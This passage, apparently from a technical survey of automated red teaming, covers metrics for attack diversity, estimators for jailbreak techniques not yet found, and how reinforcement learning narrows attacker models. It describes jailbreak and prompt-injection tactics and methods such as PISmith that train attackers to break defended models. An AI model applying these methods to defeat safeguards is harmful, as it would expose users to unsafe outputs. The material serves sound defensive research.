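novelty = 1 − average cosine similarity to the *k* most similar attacks in the archive

The measure compares each attack's goal-erased embedding with its *k* = 16 nearest neighbors in the archive. This works better than averaging over the whole archive, because an exact copy of one old attack can still be far from most of the others.

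An attacker that cycles through the same ten techniques every round has high variety but almost no novelty. The attacker in OpenAI's controlled runs moved to another strategy whenever the defender patched the current one, so it would show low variety in most single batches even though it kept finding novel attacks. Novelty is often more useful than variety for detecting repertoire exhaustion. If novelty stays low for several rounds while the breach rate falls, the defender may only be learning to resist a fixed set of attacks.

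As the archive grows, each new attack is more likely to have a close neighbor in it, so measured novelty declines even if the attacker keeps exploring at the same pace. Comparing each round with a random sample of fixed size from the archive avoids this. Discarding old attacks can inflate novelty, because an old technique may count as new when it returns. Song and colleagues, for example, keep only the last 15 training steps. That may be fine for training an attacker, but a developer who wants to measure exhaustion should sample from all earlier rounds.

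TreeTeaming (Li et al.) uses nearest neighbors differently. It embeds the name and prompt of each strategy its system has produced, then measures how far apart the strategies are and how evenly they are spread. The system writes the names itself, so giving one technique two names can increase the score. A blunter measure, which requires a taxonomy, avoids this problem by listing the techniques that appear in the current round but in no earlier one.

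### All valid attacks, or only the successful ones

Coverage and ASPIRE's count of unique vulnerabilities include only successful attacks. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't separate changes in the attacker from changes in the defender. Suppose a frozen attacker writes 100 attacks with each of ten techniques in every round. In round 1, the defender fails against 20% of the attacks with each technique, so all ten techniques almost certainly appear among the successes. After training, it fails against only two of the techniques. Coverage drops from ten techniques to two, although the attacker hasn't changed.

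Rarefaction can correct for a drop in the number of successful attacks if the defender has improved equally against every technique, since the mix of successes stays the same. If the defender has improved only against some techniques, the mix also changes, and rarefaction doesn't correct for that.

AutoPI's results against Claude Haiku 5.5 are close to a real example. AutoPI used the same attack-writing model and the same 132 sub-techniques as it did against Qwen3.6-35B, but it broke only 6 of 97 scenarios and covered 9 techniques instead of 31. Most of that difference must come from the defender and the much smaller number of successes, though the labeling was also stricter. Climbing the Hill covered 7 techniques, but AutoPI's lead of two means little with so few successes.

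The remedy is to measure diversity both among successful attacks and among all valid attacks, meaning those that reached the defender and still pursued the goal. If diversity falls among successful attacks but holds steady among valid ones, the change came from the defender. If both fall, the attacker is using a narrower range of techniques, and the defender may have improved as well. Tava's Attack Diversity Retention, which a later section covers, compares the diversity of a trained attacker's attacks with that of the untrained attacker's. Labeling every failure would take a lot of work, since AutoPI's full run on AgentDojo made about 305,000 attempts, but a random sample from each round is enough to estimate the shares of the common techniques.

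Counting all valid attacks also has a weakness, because attacks can be varied without being effective. When Song and colleagues gave diversity credit to ineffective attacks too, measured diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but first-try success fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. One way to avoid this is to run each round's attacks against a frozen copy of an early defender and measure the diversity of those that succeed. Because the defender is frozen, the standard for success stays the same from round to round.

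## Estimating how many working attacks remain unfound

Coverage counts the techniques that have already worked, but it doesn't show how many others would work if the attacker kept going. Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch 200 butterflies of 12 species and want to estimate how many species they missed. Their estimators apply to red teaming if we treat each successful attack as an individual and its technique as its species. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes another use, in which the statisticians Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as a sample of words and asked how much of his vocabulary never appeared in them.

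All these methods rely on the number of techniques that have been found only rarely. If many have turned up only once, the sample has probably missed others by chance, but it has probably missed few if nearly every technique has turned up dozens of times.

### The chance of a new technique

Suppose the attacker and defender do not change, each successful attack uses one technique, and successes are independent. Let *pₜ* be the chance that a success uses technique *t*.

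1. The chance that *n* successes all miss technique *t* is (1 − pₜ)ⁿ. The expected chance that the next success uses an unseen technique is therefore Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)ⁿ.
2. Among *n* + 1 successes, the chance that *t* appears exactly once is (n + 1)pₜ(1 − pₜ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all techniques gives the expected number of singletons, the techniques that appear once.
3. Dividing the expected number of singletons by *n* + 1 gives exactly the expression in step 1.

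So the share of singletons in a sample estimates the chance that the next success uses something new. With f₁ singletons, and ignoring the small difference between *n* and *n* + 1,

chance of a new technique ≈ f₁ / n

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes and his colleague I. J. Good later published.

Suppose a batch of 200 successful attacks contains 12 techniques, 3 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next success uses a new technique is then 3/200, or 1.5%, so finding one should take about 67 more successes. If 9% of attacks succeed, that means about 740 more attacks. The estimate is rough because three is a small count. If the number of techniques seen once follows a Poisson distribution, a 95% interval for the chance runs from about 0.3% to 4.4%.

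### The number of unseen techniques

The Chao1 estimator uses f₂, the number of techniques that appear exactly twice, to estimate the total:

total ≈ techniques seen + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, this gives 12 + 0.995 × 9/4, or about 14 techniques, two of them unseen.

Apart from sampling error, Chao1 gives a lower bound on the total number of working techniques, and it is close to the true total only if the rare and unseen techniques are about equally likely. No estimator can rule out a long tail of very rare techniques. If 100 further techniques together accounted for 1% of successes, a batch of 200 successes would include none of them 13% of the time.

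Labeling errors matter more here than in most measures of diversity, because a false label often creates a singleton. Two false singletons in the example would raise the estimated chance of a new technique from 1.5% to 2.5% and the estimated total from 14 techniques to 20.

Another problem is that when attacks combine several techniques, f₁/n estimates the expected number of new techniques in the next success, which can be much higher than the chance of finding any. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses this problem in software testing by counting the samples that contain at least one singleton. If all three singletons in the example came from one attack, the estimate would be 1/200, or 0.5%. In tests on eight programs, this method had about one-fifth the median error of the usual one.

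### What software testers learned

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that crash it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an individual and the path it takes through the code as its species. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image library for a week.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Singletons | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
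|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | 99.7% |

At 12 hours, the estimates correctly indicated that continuing was worthwhile. The 24-hour figures imply a total of about 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found more than that by the end of the week.

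Such underestimates arise partly because the search adapts. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them further, so paths that were very unlikely become easier to reach. The estimators assume that the probability of reaching each path stays fixed. In later runs on the same library, the number of paths seemed to level off during the first 18 hours and then jumped. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators that ignore adaptation substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who relied on these estimators might need to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

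A discovery curve, which plots the number of species found against effort, can also look flat too early. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs in *Reachable Coverage*. The curves seemed to level off when time was plotted on an ordinary scale, but only one program's did on a logarithmic scale. For 22 programs the logarithmic plot was a straight line, which means that each equal-sized batch of new discoveries multiplied the total time by the same factor. Red teams should therefore plot techniques found against the logarithm of the number of attacks.

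### Discovery curves in red teaming

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, produced a discovery curve for prompt injection. They attacked an agent running GPT-4o-mini with an algorithm that keeps an archive of promising states and explores from them. They ran up to 100 copies of the algorithm for 60 seconds each, with different random seeds, and sorted the verified attacks by what they made the agent do, such as write a file or run a command. The number of attack types leveled off at four with 20 copies, while the number of attacks kept growing and reached 54 with 100 copies.

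With a filter that blocked suspicious prompts, the same procedure found only one type, no matter how many copies ran. This doesn't show that the filter stopped the other three, because a separate, longer run with the filter on found two attacks of each of three types. The two experiments also used different settings, so run length may not fully explain the difference. Results also varied a lot by seed. In one comparison, the number of alerts, most of them false alarms, ranged from 0 to 16.

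In iterated red teaming, the attacker and the defender both adapt. An attacker that is still learning will find more new techniques than the estimators predict, as happens in fuzzing. An attacker that is narrowing to a few techniques produces fewer singletons (techniques seen exactly once), so the estimated chance of finding a new one falls even if many others would work. Retraining the defender also changes how likely each technique is to succeed, so an estimate that pools successes from several rounds doesn't describe any single round.

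The remedy is to freeze both models at the end of a round and draw a fresh batch of attacks. The attacker may still revise a draft against the defender, as long as nothing carries over from one finished attack to the next. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) propose a related check in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, which is to run the fuzzer with its feedback turned off and see whether the estimate agrees with the one made with feedback on.

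### Rounds with no breaches

A round with no breaches leaves no successes to label. Böhme handles this problem in fuzzing by applying Good-Turing to all inputs. If no input has crashed the program, any crash must belong to a species not yet seen, so the estimated chance that the next input belongs to a new species serves as an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash.

Estimates based on singletons, the techniques seen exactly once, work poorly for small red-teaming batches. If an attacker tries ten techniques 30 times each, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, although any of the ten might succeed on the next try.

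A safer bound comes from the number of failures. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent attack attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate at about 3/n. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1%. An attacker with a 1% success rate would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries.

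Attacks written by one model are rarely independent. If the 300 attacks are rewordings of 10 templates, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, there are really only 10 trials and the bound is about 26%. Most cases lie somewhere in between. A standard correction from survey statistics is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where *m* is the number of attacks per template and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of attacks that share a template. With 30 attacks per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attacks are worth about 77 independent ones, and the bound is 3.8%. A round without breaches provides no data on *r*, so evaluators have to estimate it from earlier rounds or assume the worst case.

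The bound also has to be higher if the judge misses breaches. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of 48 real breaches in the test by Wan and colleagues described earlier. At that miss rate, 300 independent attacks without a recorded breach give a bound of 1.8% instead of 1%.

### Forecasting larger attempt budgets

A developer who can run only 100 tries per scenario may want to know how often an attacker could succeed with 1,000. The earlier formula for ASR@k assumes every scenario is equally easy to break. In practice the easier ones break first, so the breach rate then rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

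*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues, found that the rise roughly follows a power law: −ln(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b), with *a* and *b* fitted to the data. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why. They assume that the success probability per try varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that remain unbroken then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. This gives a simple forecast from *n* tries to N:

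ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 80% of requests break within 100 tries, about 92% should break within 1,000 if α is 0.4, but about 84% if α is 0.1. In the paper's tests, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The ranking of attackers can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the text of a request did worse than the trained attacker ADV-LLM with one try but better with 15.

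Each fit applies only to one combination of attacker, defender, judge and set of requests. The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually breaks, so the formula cannot represent requests that this attacker can never break.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead of tries. Their method can use attacks that failed, because a prompt that the defender usually refuses may still have a small chance of working. It has four steps:

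1. For each test query, measure the probability *p* that the model produces the harmful output.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among, say, 90,000 queries.

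Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider set of tests, forecasts for the most effective query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

They also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap attacker model and an expensive one with the same total budget. This method chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Its accuracy was 79% when the true difference was more than a factor of 100.

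These tests drew the small and large sets from the same source and did not include attackers who adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on less uniform prompts, which were real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the method underestimated the highest risk of a reply starting with an offensive word. One cause of such errors is that the small set lacks a rare kind of input. A better forecasting method cannot help when the common inputs reveal little about how a model handles the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make its worst failures more predictable, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial test settings.

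*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures rare failures more efficiently by sampling answers from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting them to match the real one. The method can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. This shows how close a failed attack came to working, but it applies to one given prompt at a time, and a red team still has to come up with each prompt.

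### Why a flat discovery curve is ambiguous

All these estimates describe what the current attacker would find if it kept attacking in the same way. Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail, and none uses technique D from the first section's example. The discovery curve is flat and the upper bound is 1% whether the defender resists D or fails on it 80% of the time.

Applying Good-Turing to all valid attacks, instead of only the successful ones, gives more information for little extra work. If 1,000 attacks include 25 techniques that appear only once, about 2.5% of further attacks should use a technique not yet seen. If attacks with new techniques keep appearing and failing, that is modest evidence of real robustness. It is only modest because 25 failures, each with a different new technique, give an upper bound of about 11% on the rate at which such techniques succeed. If almost no techniques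 appear only once, the attacker has stopped varying its techniques, and the flat curve provides little information about the defender.

Testing a defender on techniques from outside the attacker's repertoire shows whether the defender has improved or the attacker has run out of new techniques. These outside techniques can come from a published taxonomy or from a second, independently built attacker. The comparison by Song and colleagues suggests that one attacker can miss many working strategies, since CoFiBreak succeeded with up to twice as many as SEMA against the same models.

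Large gaps take far fewer attacks to find than small ones. One attack for each of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas would have an 80% chance of exposing the weakness to D, and two for each would have a 96% chance. But if D worked only 5% of the time, it would take 59 independent attempts with D alone to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.

Failures in such a test are informative only if the attacks were good enough to work. Running the same attacks against an early, less trained defender checks this. If they succeed there and fail against the current defender, the defense has improved against those techniques. If they fail against both, the test does not show whether better attacks using the same techniques would succeed.

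## How reinforcement learning narrows an attacker model

Most of the trained attackers described so far used reinforcement learning. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Perez and colleagues introduced this form of red teaming in 2022, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. When the reward counts only success, each update makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever worked in the last batch and does nothing to preserve techniques that work less often or have not worked yet.

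### What one update does

Tava and Bullwinkel and colleagues both train their attackers with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The attacker writes a group of attacks on one goal, and each attack *i* gets a reward rᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The method then computes the attack's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update.

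Suppose a group has 16 attacks and 2 succeed, both by framing the request as fiction. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If two of the failures also used fiction, the advantages of the four fiction attacks add up to about +4.5, and those of the other 12 attacks add up to about −4.5, whatever techniques they used.

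Some of those 12 may have used good techniques. A technique that works 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, and if it does, the update makes it rarer. The next batch then contains more fiction, so the other techniques have fewer chances to succeed.

This process can greatly reduce variety for a small gain in success. Suppose three techniques start with equal shares and succeed 60, 50 and 40% of the time. In a simplified model, each update multiplies a technique's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After ten updates, the shares are 85, 14 and 1%. The attacker's overall success rate has risen only from 50% to 58%, while its normalized entropy (the measure of balance between techniques introduced earlier) has dropped from 1 to 0.43. Even two equally good techniques can end up with unequal shares, because the one that happens to succeed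 more often early on makes up more of the next batch.

### When every attack fails

A group in which all 16 attacks fail, or all 16 succeed, gives the attacker nothing to learn from, because every advantage is zero. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group has mixed results is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

The chance of mixed results in a group is 97% when *p* is 20%, but 15% when *p* is 1% and 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%. Mixed results are somewhat less common in real groups, because successes cluster on the easier goals. Early in Tava's runs, about 4% of attacks succeeded. The formula predicts mixed results in about half the groups at that rate, but the actual share was 39%. So a defender that reduces the breach rate to 1% also removes most of the signal the attacker would need to recover.

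An attacker that has already narrowed is in a worse position, because mode collapse can stall its learning and leave it with an exhausted repertoire. Suppose it relies on technique A, which the defender has learned to stop completely, while technique B still works 40% of the time. If B makes up 5% of attacks, then 2% of all attacks succeed, about 28% of groups have mixed results, and training can shift the attacker toward B. If B has shrunk to 0.1% of attacks, fewer than 1% of groups have mixed results. Tava used batches of 96 groups, so each batch would average less than one mixed group, and his loop skips any update with fewer than four groups' worth of usable attacks. The breach rate would stay at 0.04% even though B works 40% of the time.

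An attacker can also stall before it has learned much at all. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to write prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist them. The attacker's average reward stayed near zero. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. The defense blocks nearly everything, so only a few attacks succeed.
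2. The updates reinforce the particular patterns in those few attacks instead of a strategy that would work more widely.
3. The attacker's entropy falls, meaning that it puts most of its probability on a few choices for each next token (a word or piece of a word). Its attacks become more alike.
4. Similar attacks tend to get the same result, so the advantages vanish and learning stops.

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the KL divergence, which might seem to prevent this. Yin and colleagues explain why it doesn't by splitting it into two parts:

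KL divergence = cross-entropy with the original model − the attacker's own entropy

Reducing the penalty favors higher entropy, but it also pulls the attacker back toward a general-purpose model that was never good at getting past the defense. Another common remedy, which researchers use when training models on math problems, is to discard groups with uniform results and sample new ones. Against a strong defense, this would discard almost the whole batch.

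PISmith replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which applies only when entropy falls below a set level and is larger when successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of rare successes by up to five. For example, the multiplier raises the advantage of a single success in a group of 15 from 3.7 to about 16.7. Yin and colleagues tested both changes on 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

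| Attacker training | Average single-try breach rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The plain GRPO attacker and the full PISmith attacker started from the same model and trained on the same 100 examples with the same number of queries to the defender. A developer with only the plain attacker would have measured a breach rate of 5% on a model that another attacker could break 87% of the time.

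The experiment shows that the entropy bonus can get a stalled attacker learning again, but not that the attacker acquired more techniques. Yin and colleagues measured success rather than variety, and on these benchmarks the instructions to the attacker already prescribe one general framing.

Other methods can keep a learning signal. RL-Hammer, the prompt-injection attacker from the section on measuring diversity, also trains against an undefended model, where attacks succeed more often. In tests by Yin and colleagues, its success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B was 48%, possibly limited by how poorly lessons from an undefended target carry over to a defended one. Bullwinkel and colleagues use graded scores instead of success or failure, so failed attacks in the same group can still receive different scores.

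### AdvGRPO

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' AdvGRPO method, the attacker trains first alone and then together with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender. A judge model scores how fully the defender's answer achieves the harmful goal. It also scores the attack prompt for keeping to the goal, following the assigned strategy and reading coherently. Attackers that reason before they write get a further score for that reasoning. The method standardizes each score within the group before combining them, so that a score with little spread still has an influence.

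The attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps each. The defender trains on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests. Training runs for up to 500 steps, but Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the defender from the point where the attack score leveled off. After that, they write, neither side was improving, and more training would only risk overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

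To study the narrowing, researchers trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps each against a frozen GPT-4.1. One had no protection against falling entropy. Another had an entropy bonus modeled on PISmith's, applied only to the first five tokens because an attack's opening tends to determine its strategy. The third used OPEFO, which sorts tokens by whether the update would raise or lower entropy and rescales their influence so that the two effects cancel out. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per goal.

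| | No protection | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Breach rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the unprotected attacker and the OPEFO attacker both almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the entropy bonus added documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still set every request in a harmless fictional or professional context. The bonus was also hard to tune, and raising its maximum strength from 0.10 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

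Entropy per token is a poor guide to an attacker's range of techniques because most of it comes from wording and detail. At about 1 nat per token, a 100-token attack has about 100 nats of entropy. Choosing evenly among all 34 techniques in the PIAtlas taxonomy would account for only 3.5 of them (the natural logarithm of 34). An attacker can therefore narrow to a single technique with hardly any change in token entropy, and it can regain the lost entropy by varying its phrasing.

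This also explains why an entropy bonus could help so much in PISmith and so little here. The PISmith attacker faced a defense that blocked nearly everything, and more random wording gave it its first successes to learn from. The AdvGRPO attacker was already succeeding 84% of the time, so it had plenty of reward signal, all of it favoring novels. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that restoring variety probably requires a reward based on strategy or meaning, which the next section covers. They also suggest a simpler approach, giving the attacker several different system prompts during training, but did not test it.

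The defenders from the full co-training runs improved unevenly. The table shows breach rates on four sets of harmful prompts. DAN is the collection of publicly circulated role-play jailbreaks mentioned in the first section.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained against 7B attacker | Trained against 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
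| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

With the stronger attacker, the breach rate fell by at least three-quarters on every benchmark except DAN, where it fell by 39%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain the smaller drop on DAN. If the defender mostly practiced on requests written as novels, it would plausibly do worse on jailbreaks built differently. But this is a conjecture, because they did not train a defender against a more varied attacker for comparison. Their study of narrowing also used a frozen GPT-4.1, not the defender in these runs.

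The training method is another possible explanation. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, co-trained attackers and defenders starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a judge chose the better of two outputs and the models learned from those preferences, the defender's breach rate on DAN fell from 36.3% to 10.3%. When they used GRPO with numerical scores instead, training was unstable and the breach rate on DAN was 31.7%. They didn't measure how varied the attacks were in either case. So the weak DAN result could come from narrow attacks, from the way the scores were produced or from the optimizer, and these studies can't separate the three. (The two groups also used different judges, so their breach rates are not directly comparable.)

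### Tava's reproduction

Tava set out to reproduce the narrowing with a simpler reward, success only, and with a measure and a threshold fixed in advance. He calls the measure Attack Diversity Retention, or ADR. For each goal *b*, let d_b be the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the attacks on that goal. Then

ADR = (sum of d_b for the trained attacker) / (sum of d_b for the untrained attacker)

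An ADR of 1 means the attacks on each goal are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone.

Both attackers wrote eight attacks on each of 26 goals kept out of training, and the calculation used the 25 goals for which the untrained attacker produced at least two valid attacks. To count as narrowed, a run needed an ADR below 0.75 with its whole 95% confidence interval below 0.75. Its first-try success against the original defender also had to be at least 10 points higher than before training, which ruled out attackers that had simply broken down. Three runs of 12 rounds gave these results:

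| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after 12 rounds, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success against the original defender, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success against the original defender, after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |
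| Share of successes using hypothetical framing, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. ADR declined unevenly. It rose to 1.41 after the first update in Run 1 and to 1.66 after the second update in Run 2. Late in Run 1, it rose again from 0.66 to 0.83 over two updates. A developer who checked only once, early on, could have concluded that training was making the attacker more varied.

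As hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, became more common, it mainly replaced two other techniques. Pooled over the three runs, requests for the harmful content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% of successes early in training to 16% at the end, and attempts to override the defender's instructions fell from 17% to 8%. None of the untrained attackers' 20 successes used hypothetical framing, so training seems to have made a nearly unused technique effective before the attackers concentrated on it.

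The runs ended with very different mixes of techniques. In Run 1, 79% of the last successes used hypothetical framing. In Run 3, 32% of successes used hypothetical framing, 30% harmless-looking backstories, 19% changes of format and 17% instruction overrides, and this mix changed little over the run. Yet both runs had an ADR of 0.63. An attacker can write more similar attacks on each goal and still use several techniques overall, so ADR alone doesn't show how much of the repertoire is left. The technique labels are rough because software assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, using the same encoder that ADR relies on, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

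#### Longer attacks

Part of the drop in ADR may come from attacks getting longer. Average attack length nearly doubled in Run 1, grew by 16% in Run 2 and slightly more than doubled in Run 3. Longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, with an average distance of about 0.25 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 for the longest third.

Tava therefore also compared only pairs of similar length. This raised the final ADR values to between 0.68 and 0.72, so length seems to account for about a fifth of the measured loss. It may account for more, because the band for the longest attacks had no upper limit and contained almost all the trained attacker's pairs in Runs 1 and 3. The adjusted confidence intervals no longer lay entirely below 0.75, but they stayed below 1. Run 2 is some evidence that length doesn't explain all of the loss, since its attacks grew least in length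 but its ADR fell slightly more than in the other runs.

#### When the runs stopped

Tava decided to end training at round 12, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the latest confidence intervals were below 0.75 in all three runs. Because ADR fluctuates and he stopped when it was low, the result looks stronger than it would have at a stopping point fixed in advance. The final checks came after the decision, but they shared 47 to 74% of their attacks with the previous measurements, so they add little independent evidence.

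The typical change between measurements was 0.04 to 0.06, about the same as the margin by which the intervals cleared the threshold. A different stopping point could therefore have changed whether each run met the criterion. It is much less likely to have changed the finding that diversity fell, because the upper ends of the final intervals were all around 0.70, and an ADR of 1 would mean no loss.

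#### The missing comparison

All three attackers trained against a defender that was also training. Tava measured success against a frozen copy of the original defender, but he had no comparison run in which the attacker trained against a frozen defender, so his study can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing, reduced it or made no difference. The AdvGRPO attackers narrowed against a frozen GPT-4.1, so narrowing can occur without co-training.

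#### Less varied and more effective

The attackers became less varied and more effective at the same time, which is the most useful result for interpreting a breach rate. Across the checkpoints of each run, ADR and first-try success against the frozen defender had a rank correlation between −0.84 and −0.91. Both changed steadily during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

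Loss of diversity alone is therefore not evidence that a falling breach rate is misleading. Suppose a developer sees the breach rate fall from 30% to 10% while ADR falls to 0.6. If the attacker's success against a frozen early defender rose over the same period, a weaker attacker can't explain the fall. The current defender must be resisting attacks that would have beaten the early one. It may still fail against techniques the attacker has dropped, so the improvement could be real but narrow.

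Tava's runs did not include such a fall. The median share of attacks that succeeded against the defender in training rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three. The defender trained on at most 64 successful attacks per round, while the attacker trained twice per round on up to 512 attacks each time. The experiment does not show what happens to a narrowed attacker once the defender catches up.

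### Fixed and moving defenders

Liu and colleagues made the comparison that Tava's study lacks, though with a different setup. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, so training in either role changes the other's opponent. They compared this method with training an attacker against a fixed defender. Their learning algorithm, RE++, unlike GRPO, does not compare attacks within a group on one goal, so the experiment also tests whether narrowing occurs only with GRPO.

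GPT-4o labeled about 250 attacks from the end of each kind of training, all written for the same requests, by choosing each attack's main tactic from a list of 35. The effective number of tactics in the table is 2 to the power of the entropy, in bits, of the distribution of these labels. It equals the number of tactics the attacker uses if it uses them all equally, and is lower if it uses some more than others.

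| | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker trained against a fixed defender narrowed severely, so narrowing is not unique to GRPO. It mostly embedded the request in a detailed narrative. This resembles the crime novels in AdvGRPO and the hypothetical framing in Tava's runs, even though the three studies used different defenders and rewards. Separately trained jailbreak attackers may therefore share many tactics, and pooling several could add less variety than a developer hopes.

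Self-play preserved more variety, probably because a tactic stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it. Even so, the self-play attacker used just five of the 35 tactics for 99% of its attacks. The difference in variety was smaller on harmless requests that the attacker had to make look suspicious, where the effective number of tactics was about 4.9 with self-play and 3.3 without it.

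A changing defender did not by itself keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that each role writes before its move, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, measured by wording and embeddings. Tava's attackers also narrowed against a changing defender. One plausible reason is that his defender never caught up, so hypothetical framing kept working and the attacker had no pressure to change. In self-play, by contrast, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved. No one has tested this explanation directly, which would require varying how fast the defender learns while keeping everything else the same.

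The attacker trained against a fixed defender also drifted from its task. By the end of training, only about 60% of its rewritten prompts preserved whether the original request was harmful or harmless. Some of its apparent success may therefore have come from changing the request rather than finding a better way to make it.

A developer could avoid narrowing by leaving the attacker untrained, but this can weaken the defender. Paulus and colleagues compared their usual defender with one trained against a fixed attacker, which had learned only to produce correctly formatted prompts. The breach rates on HarmBench were almost the same, 4.7% with the trained attacker and 5.1% with the fixed one. With the fixed attacker, however, the breach rate was 16.6% instead of 8.5% on WildJailbreak, and 15.0% instead of 10.3% on DAN. They suggest that training the attacker makes its attacks more diverse and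 more challenging. They did not measure diversity, and since training often narrows an attacker, the difficulty of the attacks may have mattered more.

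## Whether more varied attacks produce broader defences

Retraining a defender on a larger collection of successful attacks can leave it easier to break. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported this result in November 2026, and Zorz (2026) describes it in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. They ran two attackers from earlier sections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. They used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy on each attacker's successes, then tested both copies with three attacks that were new to both.

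| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, of 560 | 385 | 187 |
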